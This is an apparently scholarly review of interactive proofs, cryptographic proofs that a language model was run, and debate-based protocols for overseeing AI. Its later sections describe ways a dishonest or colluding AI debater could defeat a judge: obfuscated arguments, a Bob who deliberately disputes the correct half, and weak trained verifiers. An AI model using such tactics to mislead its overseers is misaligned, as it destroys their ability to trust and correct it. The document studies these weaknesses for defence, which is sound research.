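A prover with unlimited computing power can defeat Kilian's protocol. It sends an arbitrary root, waits for the verifier to choose positions, and picks symbols that would pass the test. For each symbol, it needs 30 digests that lead from that symbol to the root. The digests contain 7,680 bits in total and must satisfy a 256-bit condition, so about 2^7,424 suitable paths exist for each symbol, and the prover can search until it finds one. As an interactive proof, the protocol therefore has a soundness error of practically 1.

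A limited prover cannot open the same position as two different symbols, because doing so requires finding a hash collision. The verifier's calculations for the two symbols start with different inputs and end at the same root, so at some level they must hash different inputs to the same output.

This fact leads to a proof that cheating is hard. The proof considers a cheating prover that gets a false claim accepted with probability ε, where the PCP's own error is δ. Since the prover is a program, anyone with a copy can run it until it sends its root, save its state, then send it random positions and record the symbols it opens correctly. They can restore the saved state and repeat this with fresh positions as many times as they like.

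If every position always opens to the same symbol, the recorded symbols form one fixed string. For a false claim, no fixed string passes the test with probability above δ. The prover can gain an advantage only from positions that have not come up before, and after M runs on a string of length N these add at most N/M to its chance of success. So with probability at least

ε − δ − N/M,

some position opens in two ways, and the record contains a collision. A successful cheat is therefore also a way to find collisions.

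For example, let N = 2^30 and δ = 2^-40, and suppose a cheat works about one time in a thousand, so ε = 2^-10. With M = 2^41 runs of the cheat, the procedure finds a collision with probability of about 2^-11. If nothing beats a generic search for collisions in 256-bit digests, reaching that probability takes about 2^123 steps, so each run of the cheat must take at least 2^82 steps.

That is a lot of computation, but far less than the 2^128 one would hope for from a 256-bit digest. No known attack takes as little computation as 2^82. The gap comes from the 2^41 reruns in the argument and has proved hard to close. Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues (2025) improved on earlier analyses, which had large overheads or applied only to PCPs with special properties. They also showed that a significantly better bound would improve on the best known security analysis of Schnorr's protocol, a standard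 way to prove knowledge of a secret key. A designer who wants a proven margin can use longer digests. In the example, 82 extra bits per digest make up for the lost factor of 2^41 and lengthen each path from 960 bytes to about 1.3 kilobytes.

### False proofs that nobody can find

Kilian's protocol needs a certificate to start from, and finding one may take far longer than deciding by other means whether the claim is true. Micali removes this obstacle by using the computation itself as the certificate. In his system, every claim has the form "program M, run on input x, outputs y after t steps". The prover runs the program, records each step, turns the record into a PCP, and builds a hash tree over the PCP. It then uses a second function to derive the test positions from the root, rather than letting the verifier choose them. This change affects what a cheating prover can gain from repeated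 attempts. The prover ends up with a single short proof that anyone can check later.

The honest prover's work is polynomial in t, while the verifier's grows only as a power of log t. This holds for any computation, including the long sequential ones for which the Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum protocol saves the verifier no work.

He first defines soundness with a *random oracle*, an imaginary public function whose outputs are random and which everyone can query but no one can analyse. With security parameter k and suitable constants a and b, the condition is:

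for every false claim and every cheating algorithm that makes at most 2^(ak) queries, Pr[V accepts] ≤ 2^(−bk).

The definition limits only the number of oracle queries, so an algorithm with unlimited time for everything else would still fail. In practice, a real hash function must replace the oracle, and Micali's second version of the system depends on the conjecture that some function can do so safely.

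As in any argument, false claims can have certificates that pass every check, and Micali calls a system that allows this "deliberately inconsistent". A certificate is still convincing because finding one for a false claim would take too much computation. He imagines someone walking on a beach, thinking about a statement, who sees a certificate for it written in the sand. The wind, waves and sun can count as a computer that has been running for a few billion years. If the security parameter k is large enough, even that is far too little time to find a false certificate, so the walker can believe the statement.

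Oddly, limiting a prover's computing power can expand the range of claims it can prove to a polynomial-time verifier. In an interactive proof, a prover can convince such a verifier only of claims in PSPACE. In Micali's system, a suitably limited prover can convince the verifier of any claim that a computer can settle in exponential time, which most theorists believe is a larger class. Micali explains that a prover is both a possible ally and a possible enemy, and that a verifier can safely accept more kinds of evidence from a prover that is "powerful but not-too-powerful".

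### How short an interactive proof can be

Theorists have good reasons to doubt that interactive proofs for *NP-complete* problems, the hardest in NP, could be just as short without assuming anything about the prover. Goldreich and Håstad (1997), in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication*, showed that if a problem has an interactive proof with little communication, a computer can solve it fairly quickly without a prover.

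In their simplest case, the conversation is at most c bits long and the verifier tosses at most c coins. A computer can then lay out every possible conversation as a tree with at most 2^(2c+1) positions. Working back from the ends, it takes the average wherever the verifier moves and the maximum wherever the prover moves. The value at the start is the best chance any prover has of being accepted. By their definition, this is at least 2/3 for a true claim and at most 1/3 for a false one, so the computer can use it to decide whether the claim is true.

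The other three theorems progressively relax the limits. Here n is the length of the claim, poly(n) is some fixed power of n, and a randomised algorithm may err with probability at most 1/3.

| What c limits | Time in which a computer can solve the problem |
|---|---|
| All communication and the verifier's coin tosses | 2^O(c) · poly(n) |
| All communication | 2^O(c) · poly(n), with a randomised algorithm |
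| The prover's messages, if the verifier's coins are public | 2^O(c log c) · poly(n), with a randomised algorithm |
| The prover's messages, if the coins may be secret | 2^O(c log c) · poly(n), with a randomised algorithm that can get instant answers to NP questions |

Kilian's protocol uses public coins, and its communication is a fixed power of log n. If an interactive proof for an NP-complete problem were that short, the first three rows would put all of NP in *quasi-polynomial* time, 2 to a fixed power of log n, which hardly any theorist believes. The calculation does not rule out Kilian's protocol, because some of the prover's moves in its tree use collisions, which make the number at the start close to 1 whether the claim is true or false.

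The fourth row was less useful, because an algorithm that gets instant answers to NP questions can solve NP-complete problems. The analysis stopped there because short messages from the prover are enough for some problems that look hard. In the protocol for telling two networks apart, which relies on the verifier's secret coin, the prover sends one bit per round, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that problem.

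In *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002) closed this gap for NP-complete problems. They proved two main theorems about interactive proofs in which the prover sends at most b bits in total.

- If the verifier always accepts true claims, then false claims have certificates that a computer can check in time 2^b · poly(n).
- If the verifier may sometimes reject true claims and the two parties exchange m messages, then false claims have a public-coin interactive proof with O(m) messages and complexity 2^b · poly(m^m, n).

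For an NP-complete problem with b proportional to log n, the first theorem implies that every unsatisfiable formula would have a certificate of unsatisfiability that a computer could check in polynomial time, which would mean that NP = coNP. Most theorists reject this too. The theorem gives a stronger bound under the stronger assumption that, even with the best possible certificate, checking that a formula of length n is unsatisfiable takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. The prover then has to send at least about cn bits.

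The second theorem has consequences for the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of ever larger classes of problems built by alternating "there is" and "for every". If NP-complete problems had interactive proofs with a constant number of messages and only O(log n) bits from the prover, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level. If the prover had to send only (log n)^c bits, for some constant c and with any number of messages, every problem in Σ₂ (whose questions start with "there is") would belong to a quasi-polynomial version of Π₂ (whose questions start with "for every").

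So the case against short interactive proofs rests on unproved conjectures, as arguments do, though few theorists doubt the ones it relies on. It also doesn't apply to many claims. A problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time may well have a short interactive proof, and the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum provides one for shallow circuits whose whole input the verifier can read. The limits matter when the claim depends on a long certificate that the verifier can't read or isn't allowed to see, such as the billions of weights in a language model.

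### Arguments of knowledge

Ordinary soundness is too weak when the weights are hidden. Suppose a company publishes the 256-bit digest of an 8-billion-parameter model and later claims that the model gives output y on input x. It might prove that some set of weights has this digest and gives output y on input x. But, as with the stored file, there are vastly more possible sets of weights than digests, so for almost any output a huge number of sets satisfy both conditions. The statement is therefore true whatever the company did, and proving it does not support the company's claim.

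The company should have to show that it *has* such weights. An *argument of knowledge* makes this precise with an efficient algorithm called an extractor, E, which may run the prover's program, save its state, rewind it and run it again. Leaving aside negligible terms, the requirement is:

for every computationally limited prover that makes V accept x with probability ε, E outputs a valid certificate for x with probability at least ε − κ.

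The small number κ is the knowledge error. A false claim has no certificate, so the condition also implies soundness with error κ. "Knowledge" here means only that a mechanical procedure can extract the certificate from the prover.

For Kilian's protocol, the extractor collects the opened symbols using the rewinding procedure described above. Unless it finds a collision, these symbols form a string that passes the PCP test. If the PCP has a suitable decoding algorithm, the extractor can recover the original certificate from that string. The verifier never runs the extractor because it can't rewind the prover in a real session, so an argument of knowledge can still keep the certificate secret.

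In the company's case, the extractor would output weights that hash to the published digest and produce output y. If these differed from the weights the company originally hashed, the two sets would be a collision. So, as long as nobody can find collisions, an accepted argument shows that the company ran the published model.

### Proving that a model was run

Several systems now produce such arguments for language models. In *VRMaaS*, Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026) built one for reward models, which score another model's answers and are often used to train that model. Their example is a marketplace that pays workers according to these scores. The scoring company could secretly run a cheaper model to save money, or return the score of a different answer, and no one could detect either from the score alone.

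The system uses sum-check instead of a PCP. It converts all the model's values to integers and splits the run into many small tasks. For each matrix multiplication, sum-check reduces the claim to the values of a few polynomials at random points. For operations such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. Because the verifier has only a commitment to the weights, it can't finish the check itself, so the prover must also open the commitment at the points sum-check chose. The prover must produce new openings for every request, which takes up most of the proving time.

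| Model size and input length | Time to produce the proof | Share spent on opening the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 256 tokens | 49.8 s | 76% |
| 1 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens | 94.3 s | 59% |
| 3 billion parameters, 512 tokens | 122.9 s | 77% |
| 8 billion parameters, 512 tokens | 206.1 s | 75% |

These are averages of one to five runs on one Nvidia A100 chip and a large server. Checking a proof took 1.94 to 5.11 seconds across all settings. Liao and colleagues tried 13 kinds of tampering on complete proofs at three settings, including swapping the model and reusing an old score, and the verifier rejected every one.

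The guarantee combines information-theoretic and computational soundness. The sum-check errors and similar terms add up to less than 2^-220, but the commitment is secure only if a certain elliptic-curve problem is hard. The prover also computes its own random challenges with a hash function. Liao and colleagues warn that the 2^-220 figure is therefore not a claim of 220-bit security.

Proofs for language models require similar resources. *zkLLM*, which Sun and colleagues published in 2024, also relies on sum-check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on Llama-2-7B and found that producing a 183-kilobyte proof took 388.3 seconds and checking it took 2.36 seconds.

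*DiFR* (2025) is more pessimistic. It reports that zkLLM took 986 seconds for commitments and 803 seconds for proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, and repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days of committing and 18 days of proving. That estimate multiplies the time for one pass by the number of tokens, which seems too high because a provider needs to commit to the weights only once, and a transformer can recompute its predictions for every position of a finished text in a single pass. Even so, several minutes of proving for a pass that normally takes a fraction of a second is far too slow for routine use.

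*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that keeps the hash tree but leaves out the computationally heavy proof machinery. The prover hashes all the intermediate values of a run into a tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and opens the values along one path through the network. Checking takes 12.44 milliseconds, although the proof grows to about 3.4 megabytes. Leaving out the heavy machinery saves computation but weakens soundness, because without an encoding that spreads errors out, a check of one path can miss a false value elsewhere.

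None of these methods makes checking faster than rerunning the model for someone who already has the weights and the right hardware. One pass of an 8-billion-parameter model over 512 tokens takes about 8 × 10^12 operations, which an A100 can do in well under a second, while checking a VRMaaS proof for that model takes more than four seconds. A laboratory that oversees its own model can therefore rerun it instead. The proofs are useful to outsiders, such as a customer or an auditor whom the company won't let see its weights.

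These proofs are also limited in scope. In VRMaaS, the proof covers the integer version of the reward model, which preferred the same answer as the original in 93.5% to 99% of comparisons, depending on the setting. The proof starts from the numerical representation of the input, so it does not cover the conversion of text into numbers. Liao and colleagues state that they do not claim to prove that the reward model is "well trained, unbiased, or aligned".

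A proof of inference likewise establishes only that a given model outputs y on a given input, whereas the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues have to establish that y is the correct answer. If a model states a false theorem, its owner can still produce a valid argument that the model stated it. To use Kilian's protocol for the theorem itself, the model would have to find a formal proof, and the protocol would then let the verifier check the proof without reading all of it. An accepted argument would mean that such a proof exists, unless the prover had broken the hash function or been very lucky with the verifier's choice of positions.

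## The case for checking a bounded prover with an equally strong opponent

In the protocols described so far, the verifier works alone and relies on mathematics to catch the prover's false claims. Debate adds a second model of similar ability and rewards it for finding a flaw in the first model's claims. The verifier, usually called the judge, then has to settle only the point on which the two models disagree. The prover's ability relative to its opponent now matters more than how much it can compute.

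Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Their model gives both debaters unlimited computing power and limits the judge to polynomial time. A debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the same class that a single prover can reach, but it doesn't need the algebra that fails when some steps depend on human judgement.

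*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how little the judge needs to read. Suppose the debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about the output of a circuit with S logical gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three gate values, which takes log₂ S + 3 bits, or 33 bits for a circuit with a billion gates. But this result, like the one from 2018, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

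### An honest debater with a realistic budget

Real models have limits, and an honest debater might know that it is right without being able to show it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, therefore limit the honest side and leave the dishonest side unlimited. Alice defends a claim and Bob disputes it. For constants c > 1/2 > s, they require:

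- if the claim is true, an honest Alice running in polynomial time gets the judge to accept with probability at least c, against every possible Bob;
- if the claim is false, an honest Bob running in polynomial time keeps the probability of acceptance to at most s, against every possible Alice.

Their simplest protocol applies to a claim that a program, started in a given state, reaches a certain final state after T steps. A state is the full contents of the program's memory.

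1. Alice gives the state halfway through.
2. Bob says which half of the run is wrong.
3. They repeat this on the disputed half until one step is left.
4. The judge carries out that step and compares the result with Alice's.

Take a program that starts with 1 and doubles it eight times, modulo 101. The correct result is 54, but Alice claims 55.

| Round | Disputed run | Alice's midpoint | Half that Bob disputes |
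|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | steps 1–8, from 1 to 55 | 16 | steps 5–8 |
| 2 | steps 5–8, from 16 to 55 | 39 | steps 5–6 |
| 3 | steps 5–6, from 16 to 39 | 32 | step 6 |

The judge doubles 32, gets 64 instead of 39, and rejects the claim. In round 2 Alice chose 39 because doubling it twice gives 55, which made the last two steps correct but moved the error into steps 5 and 6. If both halves of a run are correct, the whole run is correct, so a false claim always leaves a false half for Bob to dispute. No amount of computing power changes this, and the soundness error is zero when Bob is honest.

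Each round halves the disputed run, so a computation of T = 2^20 steps, about a million, takes 20 rounds. To find the false half, Bob runs the program from the start of that run to its midpoint and compares his result with Alice's. Over the 20 rounds this takes him 2^19 + 2^18 + … + 1 steps, one fewer than the original computation. The judge checks the form of 20 states and carries out one step. If the program uses S units of memory, the judge's time grows roughly in proportion to S, while in the single-prover protocol of Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum it grows with S².

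Some steps may require human judgment, such as whether a medical study has a clear flaw. Each debater predicts the person's answer, and the judge asks a real person only about the step in dispute. People disagree, so in a more realistic version Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, and if Bob objects, the judge collects answers to test her estimate. The number of answers needed depends on a constant K, which limits how strongly small shifts in human opinion can affect the final result, and not on the length of the argument. For K = 1, however, the paper's formula requires about 20 million human answers to one disputed question. A tighter statistical analysis would reduce that several-fold but still require millions.

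### Flaws that neither side can find

Doubly-efficient debate also requires that Alice can write out an argument that a person could check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a model may answer quickly with a shortcut learned from its training data, even when an argument that a person could follow would be far too long to produce.

Recursion could get around this, but only if Bob knows which step to ask Alice to expand. Suppose the model's own argument has 1,000 steps and justifying each one to a person takes another 1,000. The full argument would then have a million steps. If Bob picks one step and Alice expands only that one, she writes 2,000.

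In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, in *Debate update*, described how a dishonest debater can exploit this. Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can argue as follows:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X;
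- it has no prime factor above X.

Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the range in the same way. The smaller factor is below 2^1024, so an honest debater who could always pick a false half would find the factor after about 1,024 choices, and no known method factors numbers of this kind that quickly. Picking halves at random has almost no chance of success. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

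A debater with unlimited computing power would factor the number and win, so the problem arises only because the honest debater's computing power is limited. The difficulty of factoring, which can protect the verifier in an interactive argument, here protects the dishonest debater.

Barnes and Christiano do not expect the RSA example to defeat a real debate, since a judge could learn that testing for primality is much easier than factoring and distrust the argument. Their concern came from debates between people about physics problems, such as the behaviour of an iceberg or a ball on a string. They could build obfuscated arguments for all the questions they were studying. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats the process. After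 many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

Honest arguments about the same problems were also long, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single small step to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano give examples but no success rate, so their work shows that the tactic exists but not how often it would succeed. They conclude that a judge who hears debaters limited to polynomial time can trust only claims in MA, the class of problems whose certificates a fast randomised verifier can check. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than MA.

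*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way to expose the bluff. Bob multiplies two primes that he chose himself and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. He knows the answer, so he can catch her if she claims to be able to tell. For this to work, Bob must be able to produce questions that he can answer and that Alice cannot distinguish from the real ones. For some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, producing even one question with a known answer is too hard.

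### Prover–estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw with Bob's probability matches her answer.
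2. Alice divides the claim into q subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each.
3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right. She gains if his new probabilities imply an error in the direction she named and loses if they imply the opposite. If she said "about right", she gains and loses nothing.
4. Alice chooses a subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.
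5. In the last round a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise each round, by a factor of 80 with typical settings, so a late success outweighs all earlier losses. If Bob lies about a true claim, his probabilities must eventually conflict with one another or with the human judgement, and an honest Alice can profit from the conflict.

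Now suppose Alice lies with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice chooses is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error falls to about one point. To gain more, Alice would have to know something about the flaw that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

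The main theorem makes this precise for questions of length n. Here ε is a small tolerance, and η is an error that Bob can reduce by computing more.

- **Completeness:** an honest Alice with a suitable argument can expect a payoff of at least (1 − ε)/n, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** for every strategy of Alice's there is a strategy for Bob that holds her expected payoff to at most (the share of questions she answers correctly)/n + η.

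If the designers train Alice to maximise her payoff against a Bob who adapts to her, she should therefore answer more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly. This is an average over questions, so any particular answer may still be wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that Bob needs computation comparable to Alice's. In their proof, he uses a circuit that may call on Alice's own abilities at each gate, and its size is proportional to

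q · 2^(2q) · n · d²/η²,

where d, the number of rounds, grows with log n. An honest Alice and a dishonest one differ in payoff by at most about 1/n, so η has to be smaller than that, and the circuit then grows roughly as n³. The protocol therefore saves work only when the full argument has more than about n³ steps. For an argument of n⁴ steps, the theorem's formula puts q above 260,000, if its unstated constants are close to 1, and 2^(2q) then has more than 150,000 digits. Theorists may call this factor a constant because it does not depend on n, but no computer could carry out that many operations.

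These figures are upper bounds from one proof, and a trained estimator might need far less. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists tightening these bounds as an open problem. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training would still have to find it. The proof constructs the strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob's probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that this procedure "cannot be run".

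### Honest arguments that the protocol excludes

The completeness guarantee assumes that Alice knows the answers to her own subclaims and that her argument is *stable*. An argument is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρε. The theorem uses ρ = 1/2, so errors must shrink as they pass from the subclaims to the conclusion.

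A true claim may have a proof that needs all ten of its steps to be correct. If a dishonest Bob gives each step a 95% chance of being correct, the claim gets a 60% chance, since 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60. He can therefore understate the claim's probability by 40 points while being off by 5 points on each step, so Alice can't find a single large error to exploit.

If the claim instead follows whenever a majority of eleven independent pieces of evidence hold up, and each holds up with the same 95% probability, then the claim is true with probability above 99.99%. Bob can then cast doubt on it only by being far off on some of the evidence, and Alice can choose one of those pieces.

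Barnes objected to the 2025 result in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary for a general audience. She praised the technical work but said it should not change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty had always been to do so without also losing honest arguments that look the same to a judge. The stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct.

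Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the institute, replied that many people had not realised the problem affects only completeness, and that the result should significantly change their views. Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment and said the institute hoped to run more experiments with human participants and build datasets to look for obfuscated arguments. The paper describes stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety, because a dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument.

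Barnes has the stronger argument. A judge who rejects everything is perfectly sound, so the protocol's value depends on how many true claims it can accept. AISI itself expects most real computations to contain at least one unstable point. Requiring stability can exclude even a formal proof, which is an ideal input for Kilian's protocol. Irving mentions that a polynomial encoding like the one in that protocol could make an argument stable, but rules it out because Alice would have to know the answers to all the resulting subclaims.

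An unstable argument can become stable if Alice has enough independent evidence for each point and takes a majority vote. But then safety depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol does not check. Twenty studies that rely on the same faulty dataset would count as twenty votes. AISI also warns that human judges share biases, so asking more of them may not help.

### Does the opponent have to be as strong?

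*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same stable problems with a simpler protocol. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few of them, in which case she loses, or picks one to debate further. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining subclaim.

In their example, a claim is true if most papers in a field are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from her two thirds and finds a misdescribed one with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. If Alice had said that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, Bob could win by pointing out that a single wrong one would reverse the result.

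For other ways of combining subclaims, Bob gives each one a weight so that any set of false answers that could reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is called the *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ (a different quantity from the ρ in the stability condition). If Bob uses weights with this sum and picks subclaims in proportion to them, he finds a lie with probability at least 1/ρ in each round and ρ^-d over d rounds. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates would catch a lie with 99% probability. If each step has 99 subclaims, the full tree has about 9.5 billion subclaims at the bottom.

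This guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol with only black-box access to human judgements needs at least on the order of ρ^d queries.

Their result weakens the case for an equally strong opponent. Bob's weights depend only on Alice's stated answers and the rule for combining them, so it seems an ordinary program could take his place. A person would then have to judge the end of all of those 4,700 debates. A capable Bob who can predict human judgements could run the debates in private and show the person only the one that exposes the lie. His ability would therefore save human time but would not be essential to soundness.

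Prover–estimator debate needs an able opponent. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the result needs a condition of the form "B knows what A knows" and fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model. He suggested using similar models and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or context. In doubly-efficient debate, however, Bob can be far weaker than Alice as long as he can follow every step of the computation himself.

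All these protocols need Bob to act against Alice when she lies. Designers try to ensure this by training the two on a zero-sum game, but the soundness theorems assume a Bob who plays well. If he deliberately disputes the correct half of a false computation, the judge accepts the computation, so the soundness error against a colluding pair is 1. A single-prover protocol needs no honest party except the verifier. Using two copies of one model is the easiest way to match their abilities, but it may also help them collude. The risk is greatest after training, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues would trust Alice's answer without a human check unless Bob objects.

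Experiments have not settled whether trained models meet these conditions. Early trials with language-model debaters found some improvement in judges' accuracy, but Irving considers the follow-up experiments too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tests exchanges between a prover model and a verifier model on multiple-choice questions, in which the prover defends its genuine best answer. The paper acknowledges that a strategic prover or a colluding pair could defeat its method, so its results are not evidence about models with opposed incentives.

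## The case for testing soundness only against provers that training produces

Sum-check, hash trees and debate all need a claim that someone can break down into checkable steps. Many useful claims don't have that form. For example, whether a program does what a paragraph of English describes depends on what the paragraph means, and nobody knows how to write a verifier for that question and prove it sound. Some researchers therefore train the verifier as well as the prover, and measure how often a prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim.

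Those who favor testing only against trained provers argue that a model prover comes from a particular training process, so the verifier only needs to withstand the most persuasive prover that this process can find. A bound that covers every prover also covers strategies that no training run would ever reach. A laboratory can measure something narrower than a soundness error, namely the share ε̂ of false claims drawn from a distribution μ that V accepts when one trained adversary P̂ defends them.

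The measured share is an average over claims, applies to a single prover and has a sampling error.

### Prover–verifier games

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) have two neural networks learn a protocol by playing a game together. The prover reads a yes-or-no question and sends one message. The verifier reads both and gives a probability for "yes". Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly, and rewards the prover when the verifier favors "yes", even if the correct answer is "no". The two therefore cooperate unless the correct answer is "no", in which case they compete.

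In one of their tasks, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The trained prover sends the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier checks there. If the image has no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the most plus-like patch it can find, and the verifier rejects it.

Whether such a game leads to a sound protocol depends on who chooses a strategy first. Anil and colleagues compared eight possible orders by their equilibria, assuming that the available strategies include a complete and sound verifier. In an equilibrium with a leader, the leader picks the strategy that does best when the other player gives its best reply.

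| Order of choosing | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier before both the prover and the question (two orders) | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players at once, then the question | No | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, then verifier, then the question | No | The prover sends messages with no information |
| Question before the verifier (four orders) | No | The verifier simply outputs the known answer |

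A verifier that chooses its strategy first has to account for the prover's best response, as the designer of an interactive proof does when publishing the verifier's code. Having the prover choose first fails because the verifier can then adapt to any strategy the prover picks, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information.

An equilibrium protects the verifier against the best prover in the game, but training may stop before it finds that prover. Anil and colleagues' proof that gradient methods converge to the right equilibrium covers only a toy problem with one-bit inputs and a starting point near the equilibrium. They therefore tested their verifiers by freezing them and optimising the messages directly, which removes any limit imposed by the prover network. These verifiers resisted the attack on both algorithmic tasks, but verifiers trained with a fully cooperative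 prover were easy to deceive.

### Measuring soundness with a rival prover

A cooperative prover can also corrupt the protocol without lying. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma et al., 2022) considers a classifier, Arthur, that must tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands. A prover, Merlin, selects a small piece of each picture, and Arthur sees only that piece. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes, but Merlin can always send sea for a boat and sky for an island, and Arthur can learn this code. Arthur then answers correctly, even though the pieces themselves are no evidence for the answers.

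A rival prover, Morgana, tries to make Arthur name the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know which prover sent a piece and may answer "Don't know". Once Morgana starts sending sky from boat pictures, the code stops working, and Merlin has to send pieces that actually distinguish the classes, such as a mast. Completeness and soundness are both measured on a test set. Completeness is the share of pictures that Arthur classifies correctly with Merlin's help, and soundness is the share on which Morgana fails to fool him.

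Wäldchen and colleagues derive a guarantee about Merlin's choices from these measurements. Suppose that, against the best possible Morgana, the best Arthur fails on a share ε of the pictures, either because Merlin doesn't convince him or because Morgana fools him. Then there is a set containing at least a share 1 − ε of the pictures on which each piece Merlin sends determines the class with certainty.

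The restriction to part of the data matters, as a dataset of fourteen pictures shows. The first class has six pictures, each of a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The second class has six pictures, each of a different fruit, and one picture of all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This strategy fails only on the two pictures with six objects, so ε is 1/7. Yet each fish appears once in each class, so over the whole dataset, seeing a fish gives no information about the class. A bound for the whole dataset has to account for how unevenly features cluster in the two classes, which is hard to calculate for realistic data.

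No one can train the best possible Morgana, so Wäldchen and colleagues prove another theorem in which all three players may be imperfect. Its bound depends on how well Morgana finds features compared with Merlin. This matters because if Morgana couldn't locate the sky in a boat picture, Arthur's measured soundness would be perfect, and he and Merlin could go on using their code.

This is a more realistic demand than soundness against every prover, because the adversary only has to match the honest prover. But giving both provers the same architecture doesn't ensure a match, since a misleading feature may be rare and harder to find than one the honest prover uses. Wäldchen and colleagues tested their bounds on two small datasets, one of them the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, where they could check directly how informative the features were.

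### From equilibria to valid protocols

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) found in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the guarantee of the game Anil and colleagues had proposed holds only under narrow restrictions on the players' strategies. Without them, an equilibrium may not be a valid proof protocol, and vice versa. The game also allows only one message, which limits it to claims with short certificates.

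Their replacement lets the players exchange many messages and scores them on their worst input instead of the average. The verifier minimises the sum of its worst-case error rates on true claims and on false claims. The prover's objective is to make the verifier accept both true and false claims.

Hammond and Adam-Day then prove that, assuming a valid protocol exists, a pair of strategies is a valid interactive proof if and only if it is an approximate equilibrium of this game with the verifier choosing first. "Valid" means the verifier's error rates on true and false claims add up to less than 1.

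The theorem's soundness condition covers only provers in the game's strategy set. If that set contains every possible program, the condition is the classical one from 1985. If it contains only the networks of one architecture, the guarantee doesn't cover a larger network. Training shrinks the set further, because gradient descent tries only some of the possible weight settings and may miss both the worst input and the prover's best reply.

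Hammond and Adam-Day discuss methods for both problems. One adds a third player that searches for the inputs on which the verifier does worst. Another updates the prover much faster than the verifier, so the verifier always faces something close to the best reply. They acknowledge that their experiments used simpler training.

In the larger experiment, GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its English description. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of seven characters. After eight rounds of fine-tuning, the new protocol and a version with two provers improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone.

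Some of this gain may come from a weak baseline. The training kept only runs where the verifier had guessed correctly, which made the lone verifier accept too rarely. When the researchers replaced some of the lone verifier's guesses with the true answer, its accuracy rose a lot, while that of the interactive protocols changed little.

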